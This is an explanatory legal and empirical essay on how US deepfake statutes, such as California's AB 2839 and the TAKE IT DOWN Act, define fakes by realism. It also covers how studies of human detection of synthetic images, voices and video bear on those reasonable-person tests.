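# Legal definitions of deepfakes that depend on realism, and what happens to them as fakes become indistinguishable from recordings

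## Why lawmakers defined deepfakes by how real they look

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that software has made or altered so that it seems to show something nobody recorded. Since 2019 American states have passed laws against some deepfakes, mostly fakes of election candidates and sexual images of real people. Each law has to distinguish the media it covers from other media made with computers, such as film effects, memes and retouched portraits. Many laws do this based on how convincing the result is.

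California's AB 2839, which took effect in September 2024, is a typical case. It forbids anyone to distribute, knowingly and with malice, an election advertisement or other election message containing "materially deceptive content" about candidates, officials or voting equipment. The ban runs for the 120 days before an election and, for elections officials and equipment, until 60 days after it. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)*, 2024), the definition covers audio or visual media that someone intentionally created or modified digitally so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be a genuine record of what it depicts. It excludes small edits, such as changing the brightness or removing background noise. A judge or jury must decide how the reasonable person, an imagined observer who is ordinary and sensible,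 would react.

Suppose three people each publish a picture of the same candidate taking a bribe that never happened. One draws a cartoon, one pastes the candidate's head clumsily onto a stock photograph, and one generates an image that looks like a frame from a security camera. All three make the same false accusation, but AB 2839 clearly covers the generated image, clearly leaves out the cartoon, and covers the pasted head only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a real photograph.

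A lawsuit under AB 2839 therefore fails if a reasonable person would not take the clip for a recording. Only if the clip meets that definition does it matter whether the plaintiff can prove malice, meaning that the distributor knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and show that harm was reasonably likely. Definitions work the same way in statutes that impose a criminal penalty or a duty to attach a label. A realism test is a requirement that media be convincing enough for some stated viewer to take it as authentic. A federal judge soon blocked enforcement of AB 2839, on 2 October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, but similar definitions had already existed for six years.

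### From a failed Senate bill to state law

In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron circulated a draft of *Deep Fakes* (2019), the article that framed the problem for many legislators. They warned of tools that could alter or invent video and audio in highly realistic, hard-to-detect ways. One of their examples was a fake video, released the day before an election, in which a candidate appears to say something inflammatory. Such a video could do harm only if voters believed it, so realism was part of the worry from the start.

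On 21 December 2018, U.S. Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska introduced the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018*. The bill defined a deep fake as an audiovisual record made or altered so as to "falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record" of a person's actual speech or conduct. It would have made it a federal crime to create or distribute one with the intent of facilitating another crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as defamation). The maximum sentence would have been two years in prison, or ten if the fake could be expected to affect an election or facilitate violence. The bill had no cosponsors and expired within days (Delfino, *Pornographic Deepfakes*, 2019).

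By March 2019, California assemblyman Marc Berman had a draft of AB 602 whose definition covered any recording that "falsely appears, to a reasonable observer, to be an authentic recording" of someone's speech or actions (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2019). The legislature later turned AB 602 into a civil claim over sexually explicit material, but Berman's election bill, AB 730, used similar wording. It became law on 3 October 2019 (Metwally, *Manipulated Media*) and covered altered media of candidates within 60 days of an election. The media had to "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic" and give that person a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would have.

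Sasse's wording reappeared almost unchanged in AB 1903, a California bill that the Daily Journal's *Proposed law indicates much is still unknown about deepfakes* (2020) reported in January 2020, and again in 2024 in the California Assembly's *AB 1856*, a bill on sexual deepfakes. AB 2839 adopted the wording only after it was introduced. The California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) shows that the February 2024 version covered files that appeared authentic, without naming a viewer at that point in the definition. By late June, the definition included the reasonable person. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which addresses sexual images, Congress used a related phrase about whether a viewer could tell the fake from an authentic depiction.

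The Texas Legislature defined deepfakes differently in *S.B. No. 751* (2019), an election law that made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines such a video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. The definition does not include a reasonable-person standard, though a court would still have to decide to whom the video must "appear" that way. Legislators also removed a requirement that the video be made with artificial intelligence, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2019). California's AB 730 likewise applied to any intentional manipulation that passed its test, whatever the tool. Neither AB 730 nor AB 602 contains the word "deepfake", as Meneses points out in *Seeking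 to define deepfakes from U.S. state laws* (2024).

Lawmakers could instead have defined deepfakes by the technique used to make them. AB 730 replaced a 1998 California law that took this approach to campaign pictures. The older law was written after a candidate for the Illinois legislature put his own face on another man's body in a brochure so that he seemed to have attended a bill signing. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730 (Berman)* (2019) describes the law, which required a disclaimer on campaign pictures in which one person's image was superimposed on a picture of another. The requirement applied whether or not the picture was believable, so an absurd photomontage needed a disclaimer as much as a skilful forgery did. It did not cover doctored audio or video.

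### What the realism test was meant to leave out

Lawmakers took the newer approach mainly to protect speech that fools nobody. The March 2019 draft of AB 602 explicitly excluded satire and parody, along with any recording that, because of its content, its context or a clear disclosure, would not lead a reasonable person to believe it was real. Supporters of AB 2839 gave the same reason five years later in Common Cause's *CITED*, a set of notes defending the law against free-speech criticism. They wrote that the law did not affect things "obviously fake, jokey, cartoonish, or satirical" and that courts apply reasonable-person standards all the time without difficulty. Their example of what the law would catch was the robocall in a cloned Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the 2024 primary, which they thought would deceive almost anyone. They also conceded that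 parody realistic enough to fool a reasonable person would need a label, an exception that matters more as the tools improve.

Legislators had more than one harm in mind, and a realism test addresses some better than others. Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, transcribed committee hearings on election deepfake bills and sorted the risks lawmakers described into election security, damage to their own reputations, and what voters know. The last category included both a concern about false information and a claimed right to know that something has been manipulated. A realism test addresses the concern about false information well, but it serves the claimed right to know only partly, because it leaves unconvincing manipulation unlabelled.

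Critics objected almost at once that the test was too broad. Delfino argued that Sasse's definition "casts too broad a net" because it seemed to include inoffensive material such as computer-generated imagery in films. Whether it did depends on what "appear" means. A digitally recreated crowd in a film set in 1940 looks authentic, but viewers don't think it was recorded then. The film is a deepfake if "appear" refers to visual quality, but not if it refers to what viewers believe, although a ten-second clip posted without the title could still qualify. Delfino also objected to the bill's exemption for anything the First Amendment protects, because nearly every deepfake could be defended as parody or satire. Yet the model statute at the end of the same article keeps the "reasonable observer" and instead narrows the law to sexual depictions made or shared without consent.

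Orin Kerr, a law professor, made a different complaint in *Should Congress Pass A "Deep Fakes" Law?* (2019), on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He imagined a woman named Sally who puts her own face on footage of President Trump at a rally. The clip is funny because it really looks as if Sally is president. She hands out copies at a party whose loud band makes it a nuisance to the neighbours, which is a tort. Kerr thought she might have committed a federal felony under Sasse's bill. He was mainly criticising the clause about facilitating torts, but his example also shows how little the realism test did to protect her, since the video counts as a deep fake because it is well made, even though it deceives nobody at the party and harms nobody.

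In June 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke proposed requiring labels under federal law on media that a reasonable person would believe to be authentic, with an exception for parody that such a person would not mistake for the real thing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the definition overbroad and argued that parody often works through "momentary confusion", because what it shows is outrageous but just about possible. The exception would not cover parody that works this way.

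Publishers and broadcasters worried about who would have to apply the test. Five organisations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union of California and the state's news publishers, urged senators to reject AB 730 in a joint letter, EFF's *Senate Floor Alert AB 730 (Berman)* (2019). They wrote that distributors had no first-hand knowledge of whether material was fake and no basis for deciding how a reasonable person would understand it. They also expected the bill to cover commentary, satire and re-enactments of real events. The enacted version exempted satire and parody, which resolved part of that complaint, but newsrooms still had to guess how a reasonable person would react.

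### The constitutional terms

American courts test these laws against the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, and they use a few technical terms in their rulings.

A law is content-based if its application depends on what the speech communicates. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor is content-based, but a ban on using them after midnight is not. AB 2839 is content-based because whether it covers a video depends on what the video shows. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and usually apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a speech law to pass. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same purpose.

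The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting noted that both sides in the debate over AB 730 accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. They disagreed about whether the bill was narrowly tailored to that interest. Opponents cited *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), in which a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio ban on knowingly false statements about candidates, partly because nothing guaranteed that a complaint would be resolved before election day. The publishers argued that AB 730 had the same flaw.

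A law is overbroad if it covers a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may lawfully ban. Delfino's point about film effects is an overbreadth argument. A law is vague if its terms do not tell people what is forbidden. EFF raised this objection to Clarke's bill, which would have punished some unlabelled fakes intended to "humiliate" a person but did not define the word.

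A challenger can make such arguments in a facial challenge, which targets the statute itself, or an as-applied challenge, which targets only its use against particular speech. If a facial challenge succeeds, the court can block the law in all its applications, while a successful as-applied challenge leaves the rest of the law standing. The difference matters a lot for deepfake laws because one definition may cover both a satirist's video and a forged confession released on the eve of a vote. A judge may consider the satire alone in an as-applied case but has to consider the whole range in a facial one. The judge who blocked AB 2839 found that a facial challenge would probably succeed.

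The precedent behind most of these disputes is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made that lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the Act. The six justices in the majority split between two opinions, but both rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection merely because it is false. Government may still punish lies tied to a recognised harm, such as perjury, fraud and defamation. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school, relied on these exceptions when he wrote in support of AB 730. He compared election deepfakes to defamation of public figures, which the Constitution does not protect when the speaker knows the statement is false or recklessly disregards the truth.

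After *Alvarez*, a legislature cannot defend a deepfake law just by pointing out that the video is fake. It must also link the fake to harm, and the realism test supplied part of that link, since a fake has to be believable to deceive anyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee used the test this way in *AB 2839 (Pellerin)*, its staff analysis for a July 2024 hearing, where it argued that the bill was narrowly tailored because it required both malice and content that falsely appeared authentic.

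The same analysis weakens this argument in its opening description of the technology. The committee wrote that fakes had until recently been fairly easy to detect, but that generative AI now produced content "virtually impossible to distinguish from authentic content". A definition that exempts whatever looks fake is narrow only while much synthetic media looks fake, and it would exclude little if nearly everything that software generates looked real.

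## The parts of the test and how statutes word them

How much a realism test leaves out depends on its wording, which varies among American statutes. Drafters face five choices: who the viewer is; whether the viewer sees only the file or also its caption, source and label; what the viewer must believe; how closely the media must resemble a recording; and whether the event shown must be false. The statutes below make some of these choices expressly and leave the rest to judges.

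### Five wordings

California amended parts of AB 2839 in 2026, and the new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), took effect when the governor signed it on 19 September. It keeps the realism test, which covers only media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" of what it depicts. Legislators shortened the ban on fakes of candidates from 120 days before an election to 30 and added an exception for content that a reasonable person would recognise as satire. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 686 (Berman)* (2026), a staff analysis for a June hearing, a 2025 ruling stopped the state from enforcing the earlier version against the plaintiffs but not against anyone else, and an appeal was pending.

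Hawaii's Act 191, a 2024 election law, covers an advertisement that would "cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe" that the person shown really spoke or acted that way. The advertisement must also show something in which the person "did not in fact engage". The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both conditions and permanently bars state officials from enforcing the law.

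Minnesota's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* (section 609.771, 2025 statutes) defines a deep fake as media "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" by someone "who did not in fact engage" in it. The definition excludes fakes that depend mainly on a human impersonator.

The last two wordings come from laws on sexual images. South Dakota's law, quoted in Mohlin's survey of such laws, *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms* (2025), applies if an image would "cause a reasonable person to mistakenly believe" that it is authentic. California's penal code has nearly the same test without the word "mistakenly". The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent. It covers a synthetic image that is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of someone when a reasonable person views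 it "as a whole". The act calls such an image a digital forgery. Texas replaced an earlier definition with one that uses the same comparison.

California, Hawaii, Minnesota and South Dakota use belief wordings, which depend on whether a reasonable person would believe that the media is authentic or that the event happened. Federal and Texas law use an indistinguishability wording, which depends on whether a reasonable person could tell the media from an authentic depiction.

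| Wording | Viewer | What the viewer sees | What the viewer must believe | Resemblance | Must the event be false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, election law | Reasonable person | The media; context not mentioned | That it is an authentic record | Enough to appear authentic | Not in the definition, but in the ban |
| Hawaii, election law | Reasonable viewer or listener | An advertisement, meaning a type of communication | That the person said or did it | Enough to cause the belief | Yes |
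| Minnesota, election law | Reasonable person | A recording, image or similar representation | That it depicts the person's speech or conduct | "So realistic" that belief follows | Yes |
| South Dakota, sexual images | Reasonable person | An image or recording | That it is authentic | Enough to cause the mistake | Not stated; the belief must be mistaken |
| Federal law and Texas, sexual images | Reasonable person | The depiction, "as a whole" in the federal act | Nothing | Indistinguishable | No |

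### The viewer and what the viewer sees

None of the five wordings describes the viewer further. Suppose a realistic clip shows a mayor announcing that the city's hospital will close. A nurse who works there may know that the county owns the hospital and the mayor cannot close it, but someone who moved to the city last month may not. A court would have to decide how much local knowledge a reasonable person has.

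California's law refers to two hypothetical people besides the reasonable person. It covers a fake of a candidate only if the fake is material to "a voter's electoral decisions" or to public confidence in the election, and it requires some labels to be readable by "the average viewer". A court could therefore find that a clip would influence voters and still dismiss the case because a reasonable person would not have taken it for a recording.

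The reasonable person is a legal standard, so evidence that a clip fooled some real people does not prove that it would fool a reasonable one. The Hawaii court still gave such evidence weight. The plaintiffs were the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts political humour on social media. State lawyers argued that no reasonable viewer could take self-described satire for fact. The court replied that people had mistaken the Bee's stories for real news and that fact-checkers had examined them. Because the plaintiffs had sued before anyone tried to enforce the law, they only had to show at that stage that it arguably covered their posts. The ruling therefore does not show how a court would apply the test to a particular image at trial.

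The state's argument also assumed that viewers would know who had published the image. Whether that knowledge counts depends on whether the statute covers the file alone or also the text around it. Hawaii's law applies to "any information" that is an advertisement, which it defines as a type of communication, so a defendant could argue that the caption and the publisher's name are part of the advertisement. Minnesota's list of recordings, films and photographs points more towards the file alone, as does South Dakota's reference to an image or recording. In the federal act, "as a whole" could mean the entire picture or the picture and the words around it.

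Mohlin argues that a label would probably defeat the federal test. The DEFIANCE Act, an earlier Senate bill that would have let victims sue, had the same definition plus a clause applying it regardless of any label or context suggesting that the image was fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act left that clause out. This omission is reasonable but not strong support for Mohlin's reading, because Congress may have thought that "indistinguishable" already limited the comparison to the picture itself. Louisiana avoided the problem by excluding from its definition of a deepfake any media with a clear notice, visible throughout, from which a reasonable person would understand that the event was not real.

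California's election law, by contrast, probably defines "materially deceptive content" by the clip alone, regardless of any acknowledgement shown with it. The law exempts broadcasters who show such content in the news if they clearly acknowledge that it does not represent a real event. They would not need the exemption if the acknowledgement already took the clip outside the definition, although drafters sometimes add an exemption just to remove doubt.

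### Two meanings of "authentic"

"Authentic" can mean that a file is a genuine recording, made by a camera or microphone at the event, or that it gives a true account of what happened. A file is usually authentic in both senses or in neither, but there are exceptions. Real 2015 footage of the mayor announcing a hospital closure, reposted as if she had said it yesterday, is a genuine recording that gives a false account. A generated clip that repeats word for word what she told a closed meeting gives a true account without being a recording.

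California's phrase "authentic record" suggests a genuine recording. But the same section also defines a "deepfake" as media that falsely appears to be an authentic record of a person's "actual speech or conduct", which also raises the question of whether the person really said or did what is shown. The European Union's AI Act covers both ideas explicitly, applying to content that would falsely appear "authentic or truthful".

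Hawaii's law does not use the word. The viewer only has to believe that the person said or did what the clip shows. Television audiences often accept a reconstruction as a true account while knowing that actors performed it, and a clip captioned "AI reconstruction of the mayor's announcement" could persuade people in the same way. If the announcement never happened, the clip would satisfy Hawaii's belief condition even if nobody took it for footage. It would probably not satisfy California's condition if the caption counts as part of what the viewer sees.

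California's older election law, which began as AB 730 in 2019, treats appearance and meaning as separate conditions. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026) extended it to 2031. The condition about meaning compares the media with "the unaltered, original version", which excludes edits that leave the message intact. But a clip generated entirely from a text prompt has no original version to compare it with. A court could compare the clip with what really happened instead, but it would have to read that comparison into the statute.

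A third California law, *Government Code section 84514*, requires labels on political advertisements made with AI and avoids the gap by treating fully generated and altered media separately. Media made entirely with AI is covered if it would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, and altered media is covered if the alteration would fundamentally change that person's understanding of it.

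The state's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, had to explain what this meant in practice, and it revised its explanation. In the July draft of *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), the commission applied the word "authentic" to generated media that "appears to be a genuine and realistic depiction" of a person or place, which describes how the media looks. The August text covers media in which an identifiable person says or does something that the person never said or did. It also covers realistic depictions of things that did not exist, happen or look that way, and voices or appearances materially different from the unaltered media. Most of this concerns whether the depiction is true. The text excludes pictures that are "obviously an animation or a cartoon", but its rule about identifiable people contains no other realism requirement.

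In *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, Zachary Norton, a lawyer for the Fair Political Practices Commission, described a campaign mailer with a photograph of a real event in which AI has slightly changed the candidate's smile. Norton concluded that the mailer needs no label because it does not realistically depict something that did not occur. The photograph is no longer entirely a genuine recording, but it still gives a true account of the event. Minutes from the Fair Political Practices Commission (2026) record a similar view from its chair, who thought the law's history showed that it was aimed at deceptive uses of AI rather than all uses.

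### How close the resemblance must be, and what must be false

Minnesota's definition requires the media to be "so realistic that" a reasonable person would believe it, so the realism must cause the belief. Hawaii's definition doesn't require this, and a crude clip that convinced reasonable viewers because its story was plausible would qualify under it.

Under the federal and Texas wording, the test is whether a reasonable person could tell the clip from an authentic one, not what viewers believe. Suppose the mayor in the clip has six fingers on one hand. If a reasonable person would notice this and recognise it as a sign of AI, the clip is distinguishable from an authentic one. But a viewer who noticed the hand might still believe that the mayor had made the announcement, perhaps because a news site had reported it, and that belief could be enough under Hawaii's wording.

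But judges may not distinguish resemblance from belief. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Hawaii's governor holding signs that read "Free speech is cancelled" and "Satire and parody require labels". The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that her images would "easily" meet the belief condition because they looked "remarkably like" him. It did not discuss whether a reasonable viewer would believe that a governor had held up such signs. The court was applying the lenient standard for early challenges, but if other courts reason the same way when they decide liability, statutes that require belief will in practice require only likeness.

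The laws also differ in what must be false. Hawaii and Minnesota require that the person did not say or do what the media shows. South Dakota requires that the viewer be mistaken about whether the image is authentic. California's definition also requires a false appearance of authenticity, but its ban applies only if the fake portrays a candidate doing or saying something "that the candidate did not do or say". The federal definition of a digital forgery has no condition about whether the event happened, so a synthetic intimate image could meet it even if the person had once posed in exactly that way.

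Minnesota's wording is awkward. Read literally, it requires a reasonable person to believe that the person in the clip did not do what it shows, so only a viewer who was not fooled would meet the test. A more sensible reading is that the viewer must believe the depiction, and the court must separately find that the event did not happen. The state's law on sexual deepfakes, *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*, has the same realism condition but omits the clause about what the person did not do.

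### One clip in four versions

The mayor's announcement shows where these differences matter. She is running for re-election, and two weeks before the vote an opponent posts a photorealistic video in which she announces that the city's hospital will close. There are four versions:

- Unlabelled: she never made the announcement, and nothing on the video or beside it indicates that it is synthetic.
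- Labelled: the video is the same, but a banner throughout reads "AI-generated. The mayor never said this."
- Re-enactment: she did announce the closure, at a meeting that nobody filmed, and the video reproduces her words without a label.
- Absurd: she never made the announcement, and the unlabelled video shows her making it on the surface of the Moon without a spacesuit.

The South Dakota, Texas and federal laws cover only sexual images, so they would not actually apply. The table treats their wording as if it were in an election law. It shows whether each version meets the definition, leaving aside conditions such as intent.

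| Wording | Unlabelled | Labelled | Re-enactment | Absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Text gives no answer | Yes, if "authentic" means a genuine recording; the ban still does not apply | Probably not |
| Hawaii | Yes | Probably not; a label in the required form also exempts it | No | Text gives no answer |
| Minnesota | Yes | Text gives no answer | No | Probably not |
| South Dakota | Yes | Text gives no answer | Depends on the meaning of "authentic" | Probably not |
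| Federal law and Texas | Yes | Text gives no answer | Yes | Text gives no answer |
| Do the answers agree? | Yes | Only Hawaii's law settles it | No | Uncertain |

All five wordings cover the unlabelled version, which is the case legislators had in mind.

Hawaii's law is the clearest on the labelled version because it has a general exemption for media with a disclaimer. The disclaimer must tell viewers that someone manipulated the media and that what it shows did not occur, so "AI-generated" would not be enough on its own. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. If the opponent made the clip from existing footage, the disclaimer must also direct viewers to the original.

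California's two election laws treat the labelled clip differently. The older one exempts anyone who adds the notice "This video has been manipulated" in the required form. The newer one allows that notice only for candidates who portray themselves, with separate exemptions for news organisations and satire. An opponent who used the notice on the mayor's clip would be exempt under the older law but would have to argue under the newer one that the clip no longer appeared authentic. Minnesota's election law has no exemption for labels. A prosecutor there could argue that the banner does not make the picture less realistic, and the opponent could answer that a reasonable person who read the banner would not believe the clip.

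The statutes differ most on the re-enactment. It falls outside Hawaii's and Minnesota's definitions because the mayor really did announce the closure. The federal and Texas wording covers it whether or not she made the announcement. In California, the meaning of "authentic" affects only whether the re-enactment meets the definition, because the ban does not apply to something a candidate really said. If a legislature copied South Dakota's wording without adding a similar condition, the case could depend on the meaning of "authentic".

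Another difficulty is how exact a re-enactment has to be. Suppose the mayor told the meeting by telephone, but the video shows her at a lectern in the hospital lobby. She said the words and yet did not do everything the video shows. Hawaii's and Minnesota's definitions do not specify how much a video may differ from the event. California's election law excludes minor changes that do not significantly alter the meaning, and that exclusion might cover the lectern. The state's August text on advertising labels would be stricter if it applied, because it covers realistic depictions of things that did not "appear as depicted".

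There is some evidence that Minnesota's lawmakers did not intend their law to cover absurd fakes. State senator Erin Maye Quade, who wrote the bill, described a fake that put the governor's face on the wrestler Jesse Ventura in the middle of a body slam. "I think people would know that didn't happen," she said in Scripps News' *Sharing some deepfake images could now mean prison time in this state*, adding that the law was not meant for such fakes.

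The Moon clip is harder to classify because it contains a believable statement as well as an impossible scene. Viewers would know the mayor had not been to the Moon, but some might still conclude she had announced a closure. Hawaii's test covers "speech or conduct" and does not specify how it applies when a reasonable viewer would believe one and not the other.

The clip might match real footage in every visible detail, but a reasonable person could still tell it from an authentic depiction, because nobody can stand on the Moon without a spacesuit. The word "indistinguishable" in the federal and Texas wording does not settle whether such background knowledge counts. California's new satire exception might not help the opponent, since a reasonable person might see that the scene was impossible without understanding it as satire. The opponent would then have to argue that the clip did not appear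 to be an authentic record.

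## How well people can tell synthetic media from recordings

Under the federal and Texas wording, a court must decide whether a reasonable person could tell a synthetic image from an authentic one. Researchers have tested much the same ability in tens of thousands of ordinary people by showing them a mix of recordings and synthetic media and asking which are which. People usually score around 60%, where guessing would give 50%, but they do little or no better than guessing with a few generators released since late 2025. An overall score doesn't show whether people mistook fakes for recordings or recordings for fakes, which matters for any statute that depends on belief.

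### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. Call it a hit when a viewer labels a synthetic clip fake, and a false alarm when the viewer labels a real clip fake. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

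Here z turns a percentage into a distance from 50% on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Someone who flags 84% of fakes and 16% of recordings has a d′ of about 2. Someone who flags fakes and recordings equally often has a d′ of 0, whether the rate is 10% or 90%.

Response bias is the tendency to answer "real". It is usually measured as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is positive for people who lean towards "real" and negative for people who lean towards "fake".

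In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. The generator LTX 2.3 had made some of the clips by animating the first frame of a real video. Volunteers flagged 25.2% of these as fake, but they also flagged 24.0% of the real videos. The table compares these volunteers with a hypothetical audience that is just as bad at telling the difference but much more suspicious.

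| Audience | Fakes called fake | Recordings called fake | Correct, if half are fake | d′ | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers watching LTX 2.3 clips | 25.2% | 24.0% | 50.6% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Imaginary suspicious audience | 76.0% | 74.8% | 50.6% | 0.04 | −0.69 |

Neither the volunteers nor the suspicious audience can tell fakes from recordings, but about three quarters of the volunteers would take a given fake for a recording, compared with about a quarter of the suspicious audience.

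The example also shows why a 50% detection rate for fakes does not by itself mean that people are guessing. Volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes across all seven generators, which Shykula and colleagues call barely above chance. But if the volunteers had been guessing, they would have flagged fakes and recordings equally often, and they flagged only 24% of recordings. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.77, so the volunteers could see some difference but were also inclined to answer "real".

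### Images

Early work concentrated on faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked people to judge 128 faces each, from a pool of 800, as real or synthetic. Participants' accuracy was close to 50%, according to *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025).

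Faces from a later GAN, StyleGAN3, were even harder to detect. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary viewers spotted only 30% or 31% of them, while "super-recognisers", who have exceptional skill with faces, spotted 41%. A tendency to answer "real" could explain such low rates, so the researchers also showed a synthetic face beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. That tendency could not affect this test, but untrained ordinary viewers still scored below chance, picking the photograph as the fake more often than not. This may be because GANs produce unusually average faces that seem familiar.

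GANs of this kind were good at faces and little else. Newer generators can produce almost any scene from a written prompt, including one with people the viewer knows. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier finding to familiar people, so knowing what a politician looks like may not protect voters much from fakes.

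*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an online Microsoft quiz. During one week of August 2024, about 12,500 players made 287,000 judgements about whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and were right 62% of the time. The generators included DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, all now old. Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. The three most misjudged pictures were all genuine photographs. Only 12.6% of answers were right for the hardest, which showed American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades looked still because of the fast shutter speed.

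Matthew Groh's team at Northwestern University tested more than 50,000 participants, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*. The team's paper, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), reports that participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs, a d′ of about 1.35. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used Midjourney pictures chosen to be difficult, and its 165 users scored 54%. The choice of pictures probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies.

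The most recent image experiment, and the closest to a courtroom, is *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026). It tested 136 lay people on photographs of the sort that litigants submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, along with copies from six generators. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but detection varied widely by generator. Participants caught 93.0% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus, 52.5% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, which gives a low d′ of about 0.33 for Gemini-3-Pro-Image, where zero would mean they could not tell its fakes from genuine photographs. They wrongly rejected receipts most often, at 51.3% of the real ones. The fastest fifth of responses were 72.0% correct and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer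 on the pictures they were unsure about.

### Voices

A voice clone can deceive in two ways, by sounding human and by sounding like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) measured both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure matters more for a fake of a candidate, because a voice that sounds human but unlike the candidate would deceive few voters.

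Listeners were already unreliable at telling real speech from fakes made with older technology. In *Warning*, a 2023 experiment, they misclassified about a quarter of the speech clips. Pooled answers from many listeners were much more accurate than individual ones, so twelve jurors who voted independently might do better than one.

People judge GAN-generated faces to be more human than real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, and found that clones sounded realistic but listeners did not judge them more human than real voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that skill at detecting synthetic faces is not part of a general skill that also covers voices, so a reasonable person who is good at one may be poor at the other.

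### Video

In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers on deepfake detection and found that people performed near chance. That average covers fakes of very different quality. Shykula and colleagues could compare generations of technology directly because the same volunteers also judged clips from two older collections, whose fakes were mostly face swaps and altered lip or head movements. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the older fakes, against 52.6% of the new ones. Their accuracy on real videos hardly changed.

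Detection rates varied widely among the new generators. Volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% from Wan 2.6, but 47.5% from Google's Veo 3.1 and 33.6% from Wan 2.2 when it started from a real frame. The result for LTX 2.3 is based on 107 answers, so the true detection rate could be about eight points higher or lower. Volunteers saw easy and hard fakes in the same session, which may have made the hard ones look more real by comparison.

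A larger experiment found a similar ability to tell fakes from recordings, but without the lean towards "real". Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%, the average d′ was 0.66 and the average bias was 0.02, which is close to neutral. These participants missed 38% of the fakes, while the volunteers in *DF26* missed 47% despite a slightly higher d′, because they answered "real" more often.

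In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim tested whether 87 people could tell AI-generated video from real footage, using 36 silent clips. The viewers were right 60% of the time. They identified 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had generated from text alone, and mistook 36% of the real footage for AI. They answered "AI" for slightly fewer than half the clips, so the averages do not support the general bias towards suspecting AI that Sarfraz and colleagues describe. The suspicion was concentrated on nature scenes, where viewers mistook about 52% of the real footage for AI.

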